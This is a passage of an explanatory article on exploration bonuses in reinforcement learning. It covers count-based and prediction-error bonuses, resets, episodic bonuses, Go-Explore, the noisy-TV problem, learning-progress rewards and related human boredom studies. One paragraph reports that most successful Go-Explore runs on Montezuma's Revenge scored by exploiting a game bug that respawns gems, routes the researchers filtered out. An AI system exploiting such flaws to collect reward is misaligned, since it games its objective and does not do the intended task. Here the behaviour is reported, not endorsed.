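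Many agents also retrain on a replay buffer, a store of past experience, which could preserve the route. But if the buffer holds the last million steps, a million steps in the east will replace every trip to the west. Ecoffet and colleagues add that very large buffers make training unstable. A bonus that falls more slowly also helps. With a bonus of 1/√n, each of the ten west rooms would still give 0.1 after 100 visits, and the agent might go back once the east rooms gave clearly less.

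### Why exploratory noise stops an agent from returning

An agent may fail to return to a place even when it knows the route. Most agents with a novelty bonus also take some random actions, because the bonus rewards new places only after the agent has found them by chance. These random actions also interfere with the return trip, a problem Ecoffet and colleagues call derailment.

Suppose an agent must take 100 exact actions to reach a distant ledge, and random choices make it go wrong on 5% of steps. It then reaches the ledge on 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of its attempts. Cutting the error rate to 0.5% raises this to 61%, but the agent departs from its usual behaviour only once in 200 steps, so it hardly explores when it gets there. A larger bonus on the ledge doesn't help, because the agent already chooses the right actions and the noise replaces some of them.

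*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports a likely case of the novelty bonus running out too early. A simulated robot arm with nine joints had to put an object on a particular one of four shelves, and received a task reward only when it succeeded. An agent with a count-based bonus found no task reward in a billion frames. It earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, so it could not get to many other situations. The researchers' own method, Go-Explore, returns to a known situation before exploring further, and it found solutions for all four shelves in a fiftieth of the frames.

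The researchers attribute the other agent's failure to derailment. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because Go-Explore could also restore the simulator to any earlier moment. The evidence for detachment is even weaker. The 2019 paper presents it as a hypothesis about why bonuses had failed on hard games, and its two mazes are hypothetical.

### Measured cases of a bonus that faded too soon

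Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, recorded the novelty bonus itself while training agents for 50 million steps in small grid mazes containing keys, doors and boxes. In this first phase, called pre-training, the agents received a novelty bonus and no task reward. Three bonuses based on prediction, including random network distillation, fell quickly towards zero, because the mazes follow simple, fixed rules that a network soon learns. A count-based bonus of 1/√N fell more slowly, and it declined most in a maze where most situations look alike.

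When all rewards are close to zero, every policy is about equally good, so training stops favouring any of them. The researchers measured this effect with their bonus, C-BET (change-based exploration transfer), which also falls with repetition unless the training system resets its counts. They trained agents in a row of seven small rooms, then ran the policies in ten mazes without further training. Without resets, policy entropy was 0.99 on a scale where 1 means choosing all seven actions equally often, and the agents reached the goal in 1.68% of episodes. With resets, entropy was 0.75 and the agents reached the goal in 11.37% of episodes.

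These agents ended up acting almost at random, unlike the greedy agent in the two-option example, which settled on a single action. One likely reason is that their training included a small entropy term, which would have been nearly all that was left to maximise once the bonus had gone. A designer who looks only at policy entropy could mistake such an agent for one that is still exploring well.

Fu, Peng and Lee (2023), in *Go Beyond Imagination*, varied the rate of decline directly. Their method, GoBI, multiplies the bonus by a coefficient λ that shrinks during training:

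λ = 0.01 × (1 − ρ)ᵗ

where t is the number of steps before the current episode and ρ sets the speed. They tried three speeds in a large maze of connected rooms, where the agent receives a task reward only for reaching the goal.

| ρ | Steps for λ to halve | Share of λ left after 5 million steps | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 690,000 | 0.7% | The bonus was already very small before the agent found any goal, and it sometimes learned nothing useful |
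| 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 870,000 | 1.8% | Fu and colleagues chose this setting for their main experiments |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 million | 8.2% | The bonus stayed large late in training, and the agent could take longer to settle on a good policy |

Fu and colleagues used a thirtyfold range of ρ values across 12 mazes, from 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for an easy maze to 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the hardest. They chose each value so that the bonus would be large at the start of training and almost zero at the end, which requires knowing roughly how long training will take. For a new task, a designer has to find that out through trial runs.

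An agent whose bonus fades too slowly loses time, but one whose bonus fades too fast may never find the goal, so a designer who is unsure should choose the slower rate. The designer can also hold λ constant until the agent has reached the goal several times, and then let it fall. This prevents λ from falling too early, although it will never fall if the agent never finds the goal.

### Resetting the counts

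The simplest way to restore a bonus is to set the counts back to zero. C-BET's bonus is

1/(N(s′) + N(c))

where N(s′) counts visits to the new situation and N(c) counts how often the agent has seen the same change in its surroundings. Opening a locked door is a rarer change than taking a step, so it pays more. At every step, the training system resets each count table with probability p.

For example, if the bonus is 1/N and p = 0.001, resets come 1,000 steps apart on average. The average bonus per visit is then about 0.05 at a place where the agent spends 10% of its steps, and about 0.24 at one where it spends 1%. Resets keep both averages from falling to zero, and the bonus stays larger at the place the agent visits less.

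Resets must not come too often. An agent with discount factor γ acts as if every step had a 1 − γ chance of being the last, so Parisi and colleagues recommend keeping p, the probability of a reset at each step, at or below 1 − γ. Their γ was 0.99, which allows a reset every 100 steps on average. They used one every 1,000 because their longest episodes lasted 640 steps.

They also explain why the resets should come at random moments instead of at the start of each episode. Suppose an agent starts in room A and can go to B or D. From B it can move back and forth between B and C, but once in D it can only stay there. With a bonus of 1/N and four moves per episode, the route B, C, B, C gives a total of 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3, while staying in D gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.1. If the counts return to zero before every episode, these totals never change, so the agent never has a reason to visit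 D. If the counts sometimes carry over, the bonuses for B and C shrink and D becomes the better choice.

With resets, the bonus never disappears, so it could distract the agent from its task indefinitely. To avoid this, Parisi and colleagues freeze the agent's preferences among actions after pre-training and add them to those of a new policy, which learns from task reward alone. As the new policy's preferences grow stronger, they outweigh the frozen ones. This works less well if exploring conflicts with the task, for instance because the unusual objects are dangerous. The designer can then fade out the frozen preferences, but has to choose another schedule for this.

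Resets may not solve detachment either. After a reset, the fully explored east corridor offers the same bonus as the west one, and the agent may use up the renewed bonus where it has already been. Ecoffet and colleagues similarly object that if the bonus is restored gradually, the whole process could repeat indefinitely. Resets also did not help in every test. When Parisi and colleagues pre-trained agents on three kinds of maze with a bonus based only on visits, the agents had a higher success rate without resets, though they did not transfer to the most unfamiliar mazes.

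### Bonuses that start afresh in every episode

A lifelong bonus counts visits over all of training. An episodic bonus counts only those in the current episode, so it can't run out permanently. This was a weakness in the example with rooms B and D, but it helps when the environment changes between episodes.

*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compares lifelong and episodic bonuses in MiniHack, a set of tasks built on a dungeon game. The agent had to cross several rooms to reach a goal, and touching a lava wall ended the episode. The lifelong bonus for each map position was 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to that position across all episodes. The episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit to a position in an episode and 0 afterwards.

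With one fixed map, the lifelong bonus led to an average reward of 0.99, close to the maximum. The average fell to 0.59 with three maps, 0.23 with five, 0.02 with ten, and 0 when every episode had a new map. With the episodic bonus, the average stayed between 0.78 and 0.98 throughout. With many maps, the agent may use up the lifelong bonus for the top left corner on maps where that corner is empty, and then have no reason to look there on a map where it contains the goal.

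An episodic bonus fails when an episode is too short for the agent to see everything. Suppose five corridors lead from the start, only one holds a reward, and an episode lasts just long enough to reach the end of one corridor. Every corridor gives the same episodic bonus in every episode, so an agent that has learned to follow one has no reason to try another. Its chance of having learned the right one is 1 in 5. With a lifelong bonus of 1/√N, the bonus for the first corridor is half as large on the fourth trip as on the first. Because the bonus fades, the agent moves on to other corridors and finds the reward. In a fixed maze of corridors and rooms, Henaff and colleagues measured an average reward of 0.96 with the lifelong bonus and 0.10 with the episodic one, whose results varied widely between runs.

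The result also depends on what the bonus counts. In some tests, it counted the game's text messages instead of positions. A message that a door has opened means progress on any map, so a lifelong bonus can teach the agent to open doors before the bonus runs out. With new maps in every episode, this change raised the lifelong bonus's result from 0 to 0.99. A lifelong bonus is therefore suitable when the things being counted are equally valuable in every episode, while an episodic bonus is safer when their value changes between episodes, provided the agent has time to look around.

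### Combining lifelong and episodic bonuses

If the designer can't answer that question, the agent can use both bonuses. Henaff and colleagues multiplied them, so the agent gets a bonus of 1/√N the first time it visits a place in an episode and nothing for later visits in that episode. The table gives average rewards over five runs.

| Task | What the bonus counts | Lifelong | Episodic | Product |
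|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava rooms, new map every episode | Positions | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Lava rooms, new map every episode | Messages | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Corridors, one fixed map | Positions | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Find a key and open a door, new map every episode | Messages | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Multiplying the two bonuses never did much worse than using the better one alone. On the lava rooms with positions, the product works because the agent starts in different places on different maps, so the lifelong bonus falls at roughly the same rate everywhere. Multiplying by it then scales the episodic bonus without changing which places give a larger bonus.

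Adding the bonuses works less well than multiplying them. Across 16 MiniHack tasks, Henaff and colleagues combined an episodic bonus with each of three lifelong ones. None of the three sums did meaningfully better than the episodic bonus alone, but two of the three products did much better. One explanation they offer is that the lifelong bonus shrinks throughout training and the episodic bonus doesn't, so the episodic bonus comes to dominate the sum.

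Suppose the agent has visited one place in 100 earlier episodes and another in 10,000, and each gives an episodic bonus of 1. The lifelong bonuses are 0.1 and 0.01. Adding the two kinds of bonus gives 1.1 and 1.01, so the bonus for the less familiar place is only 9% larger. Multiplying them gives 0.1 and 0.01, so it is ten times as large. Multiplication preserves the ratio between the lifelong bonuses however small they become.

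The product still shrinks, so it can become too small to influence the agent. Rescaling it, as Burda and colleagues did with prediction errors, helps prevent this. In Habitat, a simulator of realistic indoor spaces where the rooms change between episodes, the product did better than the lifelong bonus but worse than the episodic one.

*Never Give Up*, a method that Badia and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, multiplies in a way that prevents the bonus from vanishing. The intrinsic reward is

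rⁱ = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), L)

where r_episodic is high for situations unlike those already seen in the episode, and L is a limit, set to 5. The lifelong part is α, which equals 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the current error of random network distillation exceeds its running average. If the episodic bonus is 0.5, a situation with α = 3 pays 1.5, and one with α = 9 pays 2.5 because of the limit. A thoroughly familiar situation with α = 0.4 still pays 0.5, because the multiplier can't fall below 1.

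This bonus never fades, so the agent can't be maximising it when it is meant to perform the task. Badia and colleagues therefore trained a family of policies together, each maximising rᵉ + βrⁱ with a different β, including one with β = 0 that maximises only the task reward. Their follow-up, Agent57, learns separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. It also treats the choice of β and the discount factor as a bandit problem, using an upper confidence bound computed over a sliding window of recent episodes. This lets it shift towards the task when exploring no longer helps, without a fixed schedule.

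These methods require more than a count, including a memory of each episode and several policies to train. Their components also may not work well on other tasks. Henaff and colleagues found that the episodic bonus from *Never Give Up* worked poorly on MiniHack, so they used an elliptical bonus instead, resetting its matrix at the start of each episode.

GoBI also multiplies a lifelong part by an episodic part. The lifelong part is 1/√N, and the episodic part is the number of new situations that a learned model predicts the agent could reach from its current position. An empty room therefore earns the agent little bonus once it has seen the room from the doorway. When Fu and colleagues tested the parts separately, the lifelong part did worst, and the episodic part worked in simple rooms but did poorly in larger mazes with keys and boxes. The predictions slow training. Ten million steps took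 10.7 hours, compared with 5.5 hours for an earlier method that also combines the two kinds of bonus. But GoBI needed fewer steps to learn, about a third as many in one of the harder mazes.

### Remembering places and going back to them

Go-Explore preserves the route instead of the bonus. It groups similar situations into cells, for example by shrinking each game screen to 11 × 8 pixels, and keeps an archive of every cell it has found. It then repeats four steps:

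1. Pick a cell from the archive, with a probability proportional to 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of earlier bursts of exploration that passed through the cell.
2. Return to that cell without any random actions.
3. Explore from there, for example with 100 random actions, each of which has a 95% chance of repeating the previous one.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, along with the route to each. If the agent has found a shorter or higher-scoring route to a known cell, replace the old one.

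The formula in the first step resembles a novelty bonus, but the agent uses it only to choose where to start exploring next and never receives it as a reward, so it doesn't have to pass back through a long chain of value estimates. Every cell also keeps a nonzero probability of being chosen. In the two-corridor example, the archive would hold 30 rooms. If the agent had explored them all equally often, it would start from west room 10 once in every 30 tries on average, and a random choice of door would then lead to room 11 half the time.

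Step 2 is easy in a simulator that can restore a saved state. The resulting list of actions works only if everything happens exactly as before, so a further stage has to train a policy that can handle randomness. In the 2019 paper, this stage starts the agent near the end of a successful route and moves the starting point earlier as the agent learns. It succeeded in 40% of attempts when the agent learned from a single route, and in all five attempts that used ten routes each.

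Without such a simulator, the agent has to travel to the cell using a policy trained to reach chosen cells. This takes more steps, but the policy can also help the agent explore after it arrives. On two Atari games, exploring with the policy eventually found about four times as many new cells as taking random actions. On Montezuma's Revenge, with cells based on the player's room, position and keys, Ecoffet and colleagues report an average of 97,728 points with a travelling policy and 1,731,645 with a restorable simulator. The travelling policy's score was still rising when training ended, so the gap partly reflects how long they trained.

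The 2020 version, which made its cells from shrunken screens and used no knowledge of the game, averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge. The previous best under the same test conditions was 11,618. The 2020 version also scored 6,954 on Pitfall, where earlier methods had scored nothing. The games had no randomness during exploration, and the researchers added it only for the later training and the tests. They note that Agent57, from the same year, was tested under easier and mostly deterministic conditions. Both sets of scores date from 2020 and don't indicate what current agents can do.

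Thorough exploration can also uncover ways to score without playing properly. In the 2019 experiments, 57 of 100 runs finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring route used a bug that keeps the player in a treasure room while new gems appear. The researchers had to filter out these routes before training a policy.

*Curiosity-driven Exploration in Sparse-reward Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies part of this idea to teams of agents. It adds a fixed number of exploratory steps at the end of each episode, and reports better performance and more efficient training.

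How well Go-Explore works depends on how the designer defines cells. If every screen is its own cell, the archive becomes too large to search. If a cell covers too much, the agent treats an unexplored room as familiar and doesn't save the route to it. Chance can also make it impossible to return to a saved cell. In poker, for example, no series of actions reliably leads to holding two aces.

A new layout in every episode causes a similar problem, because a route through one maze is useless in the next. If the simulator can recreate an earlier maze, the agent can continue exploring it, but the archive then needs separate entries for each maze. An agent that will see each maze only once has to rely on its policy for behavior that works in all of them, such as trying doors and picking up keys.

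## Making interest follow learning instead of repetition

Resets, episodic memories and archives all help when a bonus disappears too soon. But a bonus for prediction error can last too long. If an event is random, the agent's network keeps mispredicting it however often the agent sees it, so the agent keeps receiving the bonus and may stay with the event instead of exploring.

### The noisy TV

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing random static. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested it in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or stand still. Its only task reward was 1 for reaching the goal. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal.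 Agents that also received a bonus for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time.

The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning. The learned features that Pathak and colleagues designed to filter out distractions didn't prevent the slowdown, because the agent could change the channel itself.

After enough training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently, so the television slowed learning but didn't always prevent it. Burda and colleagues hadn't seen the problem in their tests on ordinary video games and built this maze to provoke it, so the result shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

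### Errors that more data can and cannot remove

Suppose a machine shows numbers that vary at random around a fixed mean, with variance σ². The agent predicts that the next number will equal the average of the n numbers it has seen so far. The expected squared error of this prediction is

σ² + σ²/n

The first term, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from the randomness of the next number, which no amount of data removes. The second, epistemic uncertainty, comes from the error in the agent's average, which shrinks as data accumulate. With σ² = 1, the expected error is 2 after one number, 1.1 after ten and 1.01 after a hundred. A bonus equal to the expected error would still be 1.01 after a hundred numbers, although more data could reduce that error by only another 0.01.

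*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) also attributes prediction errors to networks that are too limited or lack necessary information, and to training that fails to find the best predictor. A perfectly regular event can therefore keep producing errors, as static does, if the network can't represent the rule behind it. Random network distillation avoids some of these errors, but its bonus may stay high in front of a television that never shows the same picture twice, because each picture is unfamiliar.

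One remedy, used in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), is to estimate the noise and subtract it from the error. In the example, this would leave 1.01 − 1 = 0.01, but the network first has to learn how large the noise is. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) instead multiplies the error by the disagreement among several networks, so the bonus vanishes when their predictions match, even if error remains.

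### Rewarding the fall in error

An older remedy is to reward the agent for getting better at predicting. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out that an agent rewarded for errors will concentrate on the parts of its environment that are inherently unpredictable. He proposed rewarding improvement instead. In its simplest form, this learning progress is

progress = previous error − current error

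The table compares the two rewards for three activities. An agent has mastered a light switch, can learn nothing from static, and is learning how a ball rolls when pushed. The reward for surprise is the error itself. The reward for progress starts at the second trial, when there is an earlier error to compare with.

| Activity | Errors on four trials | Total for surprise | Progress on trials 2 to 4 | Total for progress |
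|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light switch | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Static | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Ball | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 |

When the agent is rewarded for surprise, static gives more reward than the ball from the first trial, and the difference grows from 0.1 to 0.6 as the agent learns about the ball. When the agent is rewarded for learning progress, only the ball gives any reward. If the agent's error in predicting the ball then stays at 0.3, that reward stops too, even though the agent still predicts the ball less accurately than the switch.

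The total reward for progress equals the first error minus the last, which is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for the ball. Because error cannot fall below zero, the ball can never yield more than 0.8 in total, however long the agent plays with it. This limit holds only if a rise in error counts as negative reward. If the designer replaces negative values with zero, an activity whose error alternates between 0.8 and 1 yields a reward of 0.2 on every second trial forever, and the noisy TV problem returns.

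Schmidhuber used one network to predict what would happen next and a second to predict the size of the first one's error. The agent's reward was the drop in this predicted error after each observation. He tested the method in a small world with 100 situations, where some events were random and others followed fixed rules. The error on the rule-governed events fell up to ten times faster than when the agent moved at random. He didn't report a comparison with an agent rewarded for surprise, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding progress in particular.

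*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) applied the idea to robots. Its system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, steers a robot towards the situations where its learning progress is greatest.

### Why an agent can misjudge its progress

With the number machine, the expected error falls from 1.1 after ten numbers to about 1.091 after eleven, so the true progress is about 0.009. If the numbers follow a bell curve, a single squared error has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the difference between two consecutive errors is almost entirely chance. To shrink the chance difference to the size of the progress, the designer would have to average more than 50,000 fresh test predictions before the update and as many after it.

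Testing the old and new predictions on the same numbers cancels most of the noise, so a few hundred numbers are enough. But they mustn't include the one the agent has just learned from. If each update moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome, the squared error on that outcome always drops by 19%, even if the outcome was pure static. The agent would therefore appear to make progress on static forever.

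A designer can also compare averages over longer stretches of training, during which the agent makes more progress. This makes the measurement more reliable but slower to react, as with longer windows for estimating a declining payoff.

Even perfectly measured progress may fade too quickly. For the number machine, it equals σ²/(n(n + 1)), which falls roughly as 1/n². This is faster than 1/√n, so by Kolter and Ng's result, an agent that relies only on this bonus may permanently abandon a good action.

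Activities with a slow start cause a similar mistake. Suppose the errors on a fourth activity are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first four errors look like those from static, and an agent that gives up after them misses 0.8 of progress. *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (Schmidhuber, 2006) describes agents that lose interest in things they expect to remain unpredictable "despite some effort". The designer has to decide how much effort that means. Returning to the activity occasionally helps, provided the agent keeps what it learned on earlier visits. Practicing an easier activity that teaches part of the harder one also helps.

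A reward for learning progress also does not depend on whether the knowledge is useful. If a television cycles through 10,000 fixed pictures, the agent can learn them, so it can earn reward for memorising them instead of working on its task.

### A recent implementation

In 2018, Burda and colleagues wrote that methods based on progress tend to be expensive to compute and hard to scale. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, present a version for large networks called learning progress monitoring, or LPM. It needs two networks, which they say makes it cheaper than methods that train several prediction models. The first predicts what the agent will see next. The second predicts the logarithm of the error that the first would have made before its latest update. The bonus is

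expected ln(previous error) − ln(current error)

Because the second network learns an average over many observations, one lucky or unlucky prediction by the old model has little effect on that average. The current error is still a single measurement, so the bonus for static varies from step to step, but it averages about zero once the networks have converged.

The logarithm makes the bonus depend on proportional improvement. Halving the error gives a bonus of ln 2, or about 0.69, whether the error falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.02 to 0.01. The total bonus no longer has an upper limit if the error can keep shrinking towards zero, so an agent might keep improving predictions that are already good enough.

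Hou and colleagues also proved that an idealised version of the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, including independent noise that follows a bell curve. They conclude that a larger bonus means a larger gain, but a lower limit on the bonus doesn't guarantee this.

One test of LPM used a simulated three-room maze with 2,176 possible positions and no task reward. In one version a wall showed random pixels, and in another the agent's view changed to a random photograph when it stood still. Over ten runs, the agent using LPM reached an average of 1,434 positions with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than with any other method tested. Without noise, an episodic bonus did slightly better than LPM.

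The downside of robustness was clearer in a task with a simulated car, where the researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The table shows the average share of regions visited over five runs for LPM and four of the six methods it was compared with.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
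|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among networks | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Episodic novelty, by distance from earlier situations | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error, using features that the agent's actions affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The last method lost the most, as expected from the remote-control experiment. Without noise, four of LPM's six rivals covered more than it did. In the noisy version, LPM led disagreement by six points, but that is smaller than the reported spread of LPM's own results, so five runs don't settle which of the two is better there. On these figures, a designer has no clear reason to choose LPM for an environment with little randomness.

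On three Atari games, each with and without noise, LPM had the highest score in four of the six comparisons. In Montezuma's Revenge, its bonus faded as the agent ran out of things to learn, then rose sharply when the agent entered a new area after about 20 million steps. A progress bonus should behave this way, because the new area gave the network more to learn.

### What people do when a task stops teaching them

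Hou and colleagues took their idea from research on people. They cite a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues as showing that people monitor their learning progress and tend to observe the events that teach them most about how their surroundings work.

Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, tested whether boredom depends on how much a task can teach. In their first experiment, 25 students predicted numbers between 0 and 100, earning more points for closer guesses, and regularly rated their boredom. In some games, the numbers clustered around a fixed mean, which students could learn. In others, students saw each number before guessing it. In the rest, every number was equally likely.

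The students were most bored by the games that showed the answers and least bored by the learnable ones, with the random games in between. Surprise can't explain this order, because it would make the random games the most interesting. Progress explains why the learnable games were the least boring, but it is zero in the other two, so it predicts that they would be equally boring. The random games may have been less boring than the ones that showed the answers because students needed time to find out that the random numbers had no pattern.

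In the second experiment, 20 students could leave a game whenever they liked and start another. They stayed longest in the learnable games, although they could have earned the most points where they saw the answers in advance. (The reported statistics imply 24 participants, so either the stated number or the analysis contains an error.)

An agent can benefit from leaving an easy source of points if what it learns carries over to later tasks. Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem*, simulated an agent that played a series of prediction games whose means came from one overall distribution. An agent that moved on when a game had little more to teach learned the overall mean sooner than one that played every game to the end, and under some settings it also earned more points. This advantage would disappear if the games had nothing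 in common.

The third experiment tested whether boredom also depends on the alternatives. Forty students spent 20 minutes on a bandit task, knowing that they would next watch an interesting video, count words, play a colour-matching game or do another bandit task, depending on their group. Students who expected the video found the first task more boring than those who expected to count words, even though they couldn't start the video any sooner. Students who were more bored also explored more in games that left them six free choices, but not in games that left them one. This is a correlation in groups of about ten people, so it doesn't show that boredom caused the exploration.

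All three experiments used students at one university, in sessions of about an hour or less. The students were working for course credit or money, and *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) notes that controlled experiments bring in other motives, which are hard to separate from curiosity. For artificial agents, the findings suggest that a bonus might depend on how much the current task can still teach and what else is available. Only tests on agents can show whether such a bonus improves their exploration.

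Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, turned the second of these influences into a model. They treat boredom as a signal of the value of exploring elsewhere. An action is worth its expected reward plus the value of the information it brings, which they calculate as

value of information = gain × need

Gain is how much the information would improve the agent's choice on each later occasion. Need is the expected number of those occasions, with more distant ones counting for less.

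In their example, option A always gives a reward of 1. Option B's reward starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 in every round, with equal probability. B's expected reward stays at 0, so checking it instead of choosing A reduces that round's reward by 1 on average. But the longer the agent leaves B alone, the further B may have risen. After two rounds, there is a 1 in 4 chance that B's reward is 2, so checking would increase the reward in each later round by 0.25 on average. After six rounds, the average increase is 0.59.

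Suppose the agent doesn't discount later rewards and has two later rounds in which to use what it finds. Checking B is worth 0.5 after two rounds away from it, which is less than the agent gives up to check, and 1.19 after six, which is more. With four later rounds, checking after two rounds away is already worth at least as much as the agent gives up. Boredom with A therefore grows, although A hasn't changed, because the agent knows less and less about B. It would not grow if B stayed the same and the agent already knew its payoff.

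Agrawal and colleagues tested no new participants, and they warn that people's reports may not reliably reflect the quantities in the model. In one study they discuss, a boring task raised people's fatigue ratings more than an effortful one did.

Their simulations also include a bonus that a designer could use directly. It drops to zero when the agent visits a place and then recovers:

U₀(1 − e^(−kN))

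Here U₀ is the largest possible bonus, N is the number of trials since the last visit, and k sets how fast the bonus recovers. With U₀ = 1 and k = 0.2, the bonus is 0.18 after one trial, 0.63 after five and 0.98 after twenty. In a T-shaped maze where the rewards at the two ends were reshuffled every five trials, the agent earned the most reward with a moderate k. If the rewards never moved, return visits would reduce the agent's total reward and teach it nothing, so the designer should set k according to how often the environment changes.

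## Keeping the learner stable while its reward changes

Even when a bonus falls or recovers at the right rate, the agent can have trouble learning from it. The agent's value estimates lag behind the bonus, and it usually can't see the counts that determine the bonus. Long training with almost no reward can also leave a neural network unable to learn when reward arrives.

### Bonuses that survive in the value estimates

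Suppose a room has no task reward and gives a bonus of 1/N on the Nth visit. The agent's estimate for the room starts at 0, its learning rate is 0.1, and no other rewards follow a visit. The first visit gives a bonus of 1, so the estimate rises to 0.1. The second gives 0.5, which moves the estimate to 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.14. The third gives 0.33 and moves it to 0.159.

| Visit | Bonus received | Estimate afterwards | What the next visit will pay |
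|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.140 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.159 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.172 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.153 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.094 | 0.048 |

The estimate is below the next bonus after each of the first four visits and above it from the fifth visit on. After twenty visits, it is about twice the next bonus. The room therefore attracts the agent too weakly while it is new and too strongly once it is familiar. A higher learning rate shortens the lag but, like a shorter averaging window, makes the estimates noisier.

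The agent's estimate still includes the bonus after the designer switches it off. If the designer sets the bonus to zero after the fifth visit to a room, the estimate shrinks by a tenth per visit and takes 27 more visits to fall below 0.01. By then, the agent has also copied part of the old bonus into its estimates for the rooms that lead to that one.

Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, measured the effect in a small game where a taxi has to collect a passenger and drop them at the right place. The task reward was 1 for a correct delivery and −0.1 for each attempt to pick up or drop off in the wrong place. For exploration, the agent received 0 the first time it tried an action in a situation and −1 every time it repeated one. One agent added the two rewards and learned a single table of values. The other kept a table Q for the task and a table U for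 exploration, and picked the action with the highest

Q + κU

where κ sets how much exploration counts. Setting κ to zero stops exploration at once, because Q has never contained any bonus.

The researchers stopped exploration when an agent scored above 0.1 in five test episodes in a row. The agent with two tables met this criterion after 111 episodes on average, and the agent with one table after 242. After exploration stopped, the two-table agent averaged a return of 0.08 and the one-table agent averaged −33.26, equivalent to more than 300 wrong pick-ups or drop-offs. Results varied widely between runs, and 0.08 is far below the maximum of 1. But the gap between the agents is large, and Morere and Ramos point out that an agent with a single table can never be guaranteed to act on task reward alone.

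Two tables protect the task estimates, but U still has to follow a changing reward.

### Why one situation pays differently on each visit

Suppose ten rooms open off a hallway, and an episode is long enough for ten trips. The agent receives a bonus of 1 the first time it enters a room in an episode and nothing after that. The hallway looks the same to the agent each time it returns, so its policy must use the same probabilities on every trip. The best such policy chooses each room with equal probability and enters 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5, different rooms on average. An agent that could see which rooms it had already entered would collect all ten bonuses.

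More training doesn't help the first agent, because its observations lack the information it needs. Theorists call such a problem partially observable. With a lifelong bonus, the agent can partly compensate by retraining continually so that its weights follow the falling counts, but it then has the lag shown in the table.

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) introduces SOFE (stationary objectives for exploration), a method that adds the missing information to the agent's input. For a count-based bonus, the agent receives the table of counts along with its normal observation. For an elliptical bonus, it receives the matrix that determines the bonus, or just its diagonal. The bonus is calculated as before, but it is now a fixed function of what the agent observes. The agent can also learn how its next step will change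 the bonus, since entering a room raises that room's count by one and leaves the other counts unchanged.

This greatly increases the number of possible situations. In the hallway, ten visited-or-not markers turn one situation into 1,024. An agent that stored a separate value for each would learn very slowly, so SOFE relies on a neural network to treat similar patterns of counts alike. Creus Castanyer and colleagues hypothesize that networks can do this more easily than they can track a reward that keeps changing.

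Their first tests had no task reward. In three mazes of 32 × 32 squares, agents that received the counts generally covered more of the map than agents with the same bonus but no counts. The same happened in a large 3D world with lava, water and jump pads, where the researchers divided the map into 24 × 24 regions and counted visits to each. They then placed a goal in one of the mazes, so that the agent needed 75 coordinated actions to earn any task reward. Without a bonus, no agent earned any. With a count-based bonus, three of the learning methods came close to the best possible result only when their agents also received the counts.

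One of those three used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step and could in principle have learned to keep its own count, but it still did better with SOFE. The researchers also gave trained agents a false table that marked every square but one as visited. The agents headed for the unmarked square, so they were using the counts to decide where to go.

SOFE also helped when the agent used an elliptical bonus computed from images. In a maze game whose layout and appearance change every episode, the agent reached the goal consistently only with SOFE. The bonus had been enough without SOFE in a dungeon game where only the layout changes.

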